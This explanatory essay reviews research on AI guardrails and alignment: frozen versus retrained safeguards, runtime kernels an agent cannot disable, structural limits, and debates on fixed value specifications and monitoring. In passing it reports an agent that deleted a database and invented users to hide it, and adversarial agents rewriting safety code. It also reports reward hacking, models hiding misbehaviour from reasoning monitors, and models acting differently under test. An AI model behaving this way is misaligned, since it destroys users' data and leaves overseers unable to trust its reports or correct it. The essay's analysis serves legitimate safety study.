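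An operator who rents a guardrail has less control. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. Without that record, an operator might believe that a check was frozen while different weights were producing its verdicts.

### Do formal rules fail more visibly?

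*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that the software around an agent should block dangerous actions and accept work as finished only with evidence that someone can check. For example, a coding agent could not close a bug report until the software had rerun the tests. A legal assistant could not submit a brief until the software had looked up each citation, which would have stopped a New York lawyer from filing a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented.

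The paper argues against relying on training mainly because of how safeguards fail. During preference training, a model can exploit the gap between its scores and what people want, and the resulting errors can build up unnoticed. A formal rule, such as "a person must approve every shell command", has an explicit meaning. The paper argues that this makes violations observable, and that people can fix them within hours.

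A runtime safeguard's failure is visible when a rule covers the case, because the log shows whether anyone approved the command, but not when the rule is missing, as it was for the cloud commands that AgentTrust let through. Failures of learned safeguards can also be visible, as GPT-4o's flattery was within days, even though OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Whether a failure becomes known depends largely on whether someone who notices it has a reason to report it.

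The paper also concedes that classifiers outside the model share some of the fragility of trained-in alignment. Its argument therefore supports formal rules over learned judgments more than it supports runtime safeguards over training-time ones.

As evidence, the paper surveys 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. It rates 40 as fully preventable by a working runtime layer and 11 as partly preventable. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes and then invented 4,000 users to hide what it had done. The paper attributes only one incident mainly to a system's internal goals. That incident involved CICERO, Meta's AI player for the board game Diplomacy.

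The survey shows that simple barriers were often missing, and many of them would not have needed updating. A gate requiring approval for database deletions, for example, would have worked with the same rule for years. But the researchers judged with hindsight whether a properly working layer could have stopped each incident, so 40 out of 52 is not an estimate of how often real safeguards succeed. The ratings also don't measure how much useful work the same layers would have blocked, or how many of the incidents better training could also have prevented.

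The paper also argues that researchers neglect runtime safeguards. Its search of the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) from 2023 to 2025 gave an estimate of 8 to 12 papers on training-time alignment for each one on deployment-time safeguards.

A title is weak evidence of what a paper contains. A paper on training a guardrail classifier could fit either group, and one on sandboxes might use none of the chosen keywords. Some conference pages also loaded incompletely, so the researchers corrected their counts with estimates. They acknowledge that well-known runtime systems such as Llama Guard appeared mainly in technical reports and documentation. The ratio suggests that these conferences favour training methods, but it does not measure the whole field's effort or show which approach works better.

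### Execution time as a third category

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) divide safeguards into three groups instead of two. Training-time alignment shapes what a model is likely to produce, and inference-time alignment uses prompts and filters to limit what it may output. They add execution-time alignment, which controls what an agent may do when it acts. The model's supplier usually provides training-time alignment, the application's developer provides the filters, and the operator controls execution.

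They single out execution because an agent may be able to disable a guardrail that runs inside its own program. An agent that can run Python code, for example, might replace the function that checks its commands. Their kernel is a separate program with four properties:

- The agent cannot change the kernel's code or settings.
- Every consequential action has to pass through the kernel.
- If the kernel fails or becomes unreachable, the action does not happen.
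- A signed log lets outsiders check what the kernel allowed.

Dobrin and Chmiel, whose company ARYA Labs developed the kernel, tested it on a copy of a system that modifies its own software. They set an adversarial agent to rewrite the system's safety-critical parts. Of 1,000 attempted changes, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted those parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused all 300 further changes, including harmless ones.

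The test covered only attacks the researchers had thought of, and no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment. The researchers proved mathematically that one central function refuses whenever it should, but the proof does not cover whether the operator's policy is sensible. The kernel also does not check the content of text, so an agent allowed to send email could still send a harmful message.

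Dobrin and Chmiel's description of filters and guardrails as running inside the agent's process is too broad. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, runs on OpenAI's computers. Execution-time control is better understood as a runtime check that the agent cannot avoid. A classifier could supply the verdict if the software sent every action to it.

The kernel also shows how a designer can choose which parts stay fixed. Its programmers set its list of functions when they build it, so an agent cannot register a new permission at runtime. Policies that must change, such as which software modules an agent may load, are in a separate program that restricts who can edit them and how.

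Even the fixed part needed continued testing, because formal rules can also fail without anyone noticing. After the developers rewrote the kernel in another programming language, a sampled comparison before release looked fine, but a full daily comparison later found nine differences in behaviour.

### Limits that can safely stay fixed

Structural constraints, which are limits that hold whatever the model outputs, are the main exception to the worry about frozen safeguards. Examples include sandboxes, permission lists and spending caps. Suppose a purchasing agent has a prepaid card with a limit of $200 a day. If new attacks raise the chance of fooling the agent from 1% to 50%, losses will become more common, but no day's loss will exceed $200. A classifier trained to recognise fraudulent purchases does not guarantee a maximum loss.

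A sandbox without a network connection works the same way. A new jailbreak can change what the agent tries to do, but it cannot create a connection. The sandbox can stay unchanged for years and remain just as effective, provided its software has no exploitable flaw and nobody opens a connection for a new task. Software flaws do turn up, so someone still has to install security patches, but the limit itself does not need updating when language or attackers' habits change.

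Permission lists are less durable because they refer to things that change. Suppose a list allows a file-search tool, and the tool's supplier later adds an option to upload the results. The list is the same, but the agent can now send files outside the company. The operator therefore needs to review the list whenever a tool changes, even if attacks have not changed.

The effect of an outdated list also depends on how the list treats unknown items. If it blocks everything it does not name, a new tool will not work until someone adds it, and users will probably complain. A list of forbidden commands lets new commands through, possibly without anyone noticing. An operator who cannot update a list regularly should therefore prefer one that blocks by default.

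Structural constraints cannot entirely replace judgment. An agent that answers customers, for example, has to send messages. A recipient list or a daily limit can reduce the damage from harmful messages, but neither checks whether a message is a helpful reply or a leaked medical record.

### When "runtime" is taken to mean "kept current"

A safeguard that runs continuously does not necessarily improve, and assuming that it does is the most common mistake. *Traccia* (2026) argues that static methods of checking compliance do not work for adaptive systems such as AI agents, and recommends continuous monitoring based on telemetry, the data that software records as it runs. Telemetry can reveal failures that a yearly audit would miss, but collecting it does not update the rules used to interpret it.

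Some advocates of runtime safeguards make this distinction. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) criticises NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, two products that filter outputs by rules, for not tracking gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. Its own system compares that behaviour with a reference, but the reference can also go out of date.

A customer can make the reverse mistake and treat trained-in restraint as permanent. They may then fail to retest Atlas's agent after OpenAI retrains it, and may keep runtime rules designed for the old model's weaknesses.

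Being static can also be an advantage, even though the word can make it sound like a defect. A company might replace a fixed ban on outside connections with a classifier that judges each one, because the classifier seems more adaptive. Harmless connections would then work, but an attacker who fooled the classifier could send data out, which the ban made impossible.

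## Whether updating is enough if the goal stays fixed

Retraining a guardrail usually makes it better at detecting what its developers already consider harmful. If their idea of harm is wrong or out of date, a new version may only apply the same idea more accurately. Spizzirri (2026) bases a general argument about AI values on this kind of problem in *The Specification Trap*. Like critics of frozen guardrails, he thinks the problem begins when a specification, such as a reward model or a written constitution, stops changing in response to the process it governs. He calls that point "closure", but denies that regular updating solves the problem.

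The first version of the paper, *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment* (2025), argued that developers should build agents that form their values through interaction, rather than encode fixed values in them. The April 2026 revision focuses on closure and accepts that specifications are useful as long as they remain open to revision. Spizzirri writes about the values of AI systems, not guardrail classifiers, but both depend on people's judgments about what is acceptable.

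### Three premises

Spizzirri's first premise, from the philosopher David Hume, is that facts alone do not settle values. Suppose someone compares two answers and picks the first. They might have an ethical reason, or they might have misread the second answer. The record is the same either way, and collecting more records doesn't show which choices were right.

The second premise, from Isaiah Berlin, is that values can conflict without a common measure for comparing them. A content moderator may have to choose between free expression and users' safety. Any fixed weighting sacrifices something important in some cases, and in Berlin's view there is no correct weighting.

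Concepts also change as people use AI. A developer might train a system to be transparent, meaning it explains its reasoning clearly. If the system later learns to write clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. The original training examples do not distinguish the two, because nobody needed the distinction at the time.

Developers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri argues that these remedies undermine one another. For example, a developer can avoid ranking values by keeping several goals separate, but the system still has to choose one action, and data about people's choices cannot establish which goal should take priority. The goals may also change meaning. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every possible fixed specification would fail.

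The argument is most convincing for broad goals such as "be helpful and harmless", and less so for specific rules. A company can forbid its agent to delete databases without inferring that rule from data or settling how all human values compare.

### Three levels of updating

Spizzirri distinguishes three ways to keep a system current:

- **Periodic replacement.** The developer replaces the specification from time to time, and the system follows a fixed version in between. Spizzirri describes this as exchanging one "dead snapshot" for a fresher one.
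- **Continuous parameter updating.** The model's weights change while people use it, but they change towards a fixed objective.
- **Values formed through interaction.** The system's values develop through its continuing dealings with people and the real consequences of its actions. It can revise the concepts it uses to understand values, as well as its behaviour.

According to Spizzirri, only values formed through interaction would escape the trap. He expects that a system that forms its values this way would need to interact with many other agents, because a single supervisor would teach it too narrow a set of values.

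A measure can need updating even when the goal stays fixed, and updating it can help a great deal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refreshed probes made models less harmful during training, although the labelled examples that defined harm stayed the same.

*The Specification Trap* is the first of six planned papers. It refers to a mathematical result in the second paper, about systems that developers train and then freeze, but does not include the proof. Its own case against regular updating therefore rests on the three premises.

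### Four kinds of closure in a guardrail

Spizzirri also separates four things that can be closed. The table applies them to a guardrail like Sangfor's, which the company retrains after its staff confirm a new category of harm.

| What can be closed | When it is closed | The retrained guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The weights do not change during use | Partly open: fixed within a version, but replaced by the next |
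| Objective | The target of training does not change in response to what the system does | Largely closed: each version learns to match the labels it receives |
| Oversight | People stop correcting the system, or do so only as a formality | Partly open: staff confirm new threats, but never learn of many failures |
| Concepts | The system cannot revise its categories during use | Closed in the classifier, though staff can revise them from outside |

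A system counts as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its weights keep changing. It counts as open only if it can revise both. A system that can revise its concepts but not its objective is therefore neither closed nor open.

The guardrail's score depends on what counts as the system. The classifier alone is closed. If the system also includes the staff, it can revise its concepts, and arguably its objective, because the staff decide which verdicts count as mistakes. Spizzirri seems to prefer the narrower view, since one of his tests is whether a system can revise its concepts without external retraining.

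A guardrail that reads a written policy complicates this test, because an operator can give it a new category without retraining it. Spizzirri would probably object that the model's weights stay the same, which is one reason he rejects adaptation within a conversation. His other reason is that such adaptation disappears when the conversation ends, but that does not apply here because the operator supplies the policy with every request.

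### A better detector or a different definition

Updating a detector means bringing its verdicts closer to the correct labels, while revising what it should detect means changing which labels are correct. Suppose a company uses a classifier to block manipulative replies from its companion chatbot. Its staff originally define manipulation as threats and false claims. If the chatbot starts making threats in unfamiliar wording, the staff can add examples of them and retrain the classifier under the same definition.

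Now suppose users begin to buy things because they have grown attached to the chatbot and do not want to disappoint it. *The Specification Trap* describes a similar case, in which people agree to things they would never have approved if an AI system had not built up their trust. If the company's staff decide that this is manipulation too, they have to relabel old replies that they had marked as harmless, such as "I'd be sad if you didn't upgrade".

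The company's test set might contain 1,000 replies, of which 100 are manipulative under the old definition. If the classifier catches 98 of those 100, its detection rate is 98%. Under the new definition, another 60 replies count as manipulative. If the classifier catches none of these, its detection rate falls to 98 out of 160, or 61%, although neither the classifier nor the replies have changed.

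Tests that use the old labels cannot reveal this drop. Piet and colleagues compared frozen and retrained jailbreak detectors on the assumption that correct labels never change, so their results apply to maintaining a detector, not to revising its definition.

Someone also has to decide whether the new definition is right. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the usual description of alignment does not specify whose values an AI system should follow. The chatbot company earns money from upgrades, so it has a reason to keep the narrow definition. Its users might prefer the broader one, but they may have no say.

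Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, raise the same problem for social media, where a sarcastic meme may amuse one person and offend another. They describe combining such views as a matter of ethics and collective choice as well as optimisation. More frequent retraining would not settle whose view should prevail.

### Whether revision by people counts as openness

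By Spizzirri's own definition of closure, a guardrail's maintenance can be open even if its classifier is not. When staff add a category because a customer complained, an event during use has changed the specification. Staff make the change, but it still comes from the process that the specification governs.

Having people review changes to an assistant's learned values has advantages. Tzeng and Dignum note that people sometimes compromise on a value without giving it up. In their example, a manager tells an employee who values honesty to temporarily withhold information from a client during negotiations. An assistant that continually learned values from behaviour might conclude that honesty had become less important to the employee. A person reviewing that change could recognise that the employee had made a temporary exception and reject the change.

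People can also explain a revision in words. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* compares the rigidity of objective functions with the failures of early AI systems built from symbols and rules, and argues that communicating in language is at least highly valuable for aligning actors' values. With a written policy, the staff can describe the new kind of manipulation directly, though they still have to test whether the guardrail applies the description correctly.

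But outside revision depends on someone noticing that a concept no longer fits. The chatbot's users may enjoy the attachment and never complain, and staff who think manipulation only means making threats may see nothing wrong in the logs. Spizzirri's worry is more serious for an autonomous agent whose actions create new situations faster than people can understand them.

For a guardrail, revision by people reasonably counts as a form of openness, because people decide what the classifier is for. How open the arrangement is depends on how those people learn of problems, who can propose a change and whether anyone acts on it. A company that retrains its classifier every day but never reconsiders its categories would have a classifier whose parameters are open to revision but whose concepts are fixed.

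### Fixed laws and measurable delays

Any rule is fixed between revisions. A speed limit stays the same until an authority changes it, and drivers benefit from knowing it in advance. Spizzirri accepts that every governance structure uses specifications, so he needs a way to distinguish an ordinary law from a closed one. He says a specification is still alive if it remains responsive, but he also criticises regular retraining because the target stays fixed between updates. The same criticism would apply to a law that a legislature revises once a year.

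His best answer might be that courts do some of the revising. A judge can decide what "reasonable care" means for a technology that did not exist when the law was written, while a frozen classifier's categories cannot be revised in a comparable way. But judges are people outside the text of the law, so counting their revisions also supports counting those made by a guardrail's human reviewers.

Spizzirri argues that retraining every hour instead of every month makes a specification less stale without changing its "logical status". That may be true, but the status doesn't determine how much harm gets through. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks a day, a guardrail misses 1,500 + 750*L* attacks over 30 days if an update takes *L* days. Suppose the service also receives 40 requests a day that are harmful in a way that none of its categories covers. The total becomes

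1,500 + 750*L* + (40 × 30) = 2,700 + 750*L*.

Cutting the update latency from 14 days to one prevents 9,750 misses, but none of the 1,200 that fall outside the categories, which the company would count as correct approvals in its own tests. Faster updates therefore help a great deal, but a company can measure their value only for harms it already recognises.

Spizzirri says that current methods are useful because frequent updates keep the gap between the specification and people's values tolerable. He fears that the most capable systems will learn to exploit that gap faster than updates can close it. The speed of updating therefore matters in his argument too, although he doesn't measure how fast updates close the gap or how fast systems learn to exploit it.

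Fast updating has limits, however. The continual retraining that Buhl and colleagues propose for a research agent also has to reach every copy of the model, and it cannot protect against a few very harmful errors. A system that forms its values through interaction would have a similar problem, because it may cause harm before it can learn from the real consequences.

### Tools and autonomous systems

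Spizzirri exempts tool systems, which are limited to a particular task and monitored from outside, from his conclusion. He says they need only correct specification, monitoring and containment. A guardrail classifier fits this description, so his argument gives no reason to build guardrails that form their own values.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) doubts that human values provide a single fixed target, but makes an exception for narrow tasks, where a developer can list the actions an agent may take or show a classifier examples of toxic language. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* adds that formal permission rules avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

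Even a tool's specification can stop being correct, as the companion chatbot's definition of manipulation did. Tools also need different amounts of revision. For example, a guardrail that monitors an autonomous agent is likely to encounter new kinds of harm more often than one that screens comments on a recipe site.

The line between the two kinds of system is also less clear than Spizzirri suggests. He says the difference is not one of degree, yet he also says the weaknesses of fixed specifications grow as systems become more capable and autonomous. A coding agent that works alone for a day but must ask before deploying anything has some features of each. It might need both a fixed limit on deployment and regular review of its broader instructions.

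### The untested alternative

Spizzirri thinks the strongest objection to his paper is that it is vacuous, because "open specification" may only name a solution that nobody has found. He says this objection has force and leaves the answer to his later papers. He also has no test yet that can distinguish a system that responds to moral reasons from one that only imitates doing so. Without such a test, nobody could confirm that a system had reached his third level.

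He also concedes that a system's values might drift from human values in ways that are hard to detect. People might manipulate the process, or the system might come to value whatever helps it achieve its other aims. Checking its values would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification.

Spizzirri argues that these risks are manageable because people can observe development as it happens, as psychologists do with children. The comparison is not very reassuring, because psychologists have studied a great many children, while nobody has watched an AI system of this kind develop. The behaviour of a changing system is also hard to certify in advance. Bakman and colleagues proved that a model can pass every black-box test and then become misaligned after one harmless update.

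A small experiment gives some idea of what can happen when an agent's goal changes with experience. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) studied agents that learn from rewards in simple simulated worlds. In one world, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile at the bottom gives five extra points each time the agent presses it. An ordinary agent learns to keep pressing the tile, which moves the box down.

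The researchers added a gate that decides which experiences the agent may learn from:

1. The agent first practises on experiences that do not include the loophole. From these it learns to estimate how much reward different behaviour should bring.
2. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the software trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it.
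3. It scores the behaviour of both copies using the agent's current estimate.
4. The agent keeps the experience only if *J*(with) ≥ *J*(without), where *J* is the score.

Across seven tasks, the ordinary agents learned to exploit the loopholes, while the gated agents did about as well as agents trained on the true goal. If the scores are never wrong by more than *ε*, the gate rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2*ε*.

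A simpler version had no gate and froze the agent's model of rewards after the initial practice. It matched the agents trained on the true goal in five of the seven tasks, but its performance collapsed where the frozen model contained errors. In one of those tasks, the agent has to avoid a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor is watching, and this version learned to exploit its rewards.

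These results support two of the replies to Spizzirri. A fixed goal was often good enough for a narrow task, and learning from every new reward was dangerous. But the researchers knew the true goal, and it never changed, so the experiment tested how to protect a goal, not how to revise one. If people had changed their minds about where the box should go, the gate might have rejected evidence of the change because it checked new experiences against the old goal.

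The gate also depended on initial practice. Without it, the gated agent did no better than the ordinary one in the box task. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences, and that the gate will not block a loophole the agent has already learned to value.

### Monitoring that can itself close

A system whose values keep changing needs monitoring, because people have to distinguish healthy development from manipulation or drift. Spizzirri admits that this leads to a regress:

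1. To judge a change in the system's values, the monitors need criteria, which are themselves a specification.
2. If the criteria stay fixed, they can become outdated. The monitors may then mistake a good new concept for drift, or miss a harmful one that the criteria do not cover.
3. If the criteria change too, someone has to judge whether that change is an improvement. That person also needs criteria, so the problem returns.

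Suppose an open version of the companion chatbot came to regard sales based on friendship as manipulative and stopped making them. A monitor that used the old definition of manipulation would detect only that the chatbot had become less willing to do its job. But if the chatbot could also revise the monitor's definition, it might redefine some real manipulation as harmless.

The system could also learn to satisfy its monitors. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites research in which training a model against monitors that read its written reasoning encouraged it to hide misbehaviour. An open system would learn from people's reactions, including those of its monitors, so it might face similar pressure throughout its use. Periodic testing would not remove the problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model behaves differently when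 it recognises a test, the usual guarantees for drawing conclusions from fixed observations no longer hold.

Spizzirri calls this the deepest open question in his paper and accepts that open specification may be incoherent if nobody can monitor a developing system without freezing its development. In practice, an organisation can stop the regress by giving people the final say over the criteria and letting others challenge their decisions. The people with the final say can make mistakes, but they can also recognise problems the current criteria omit. An open system would then depend on revision from outside, much as a guardrail does when its staff add a new category of harm.
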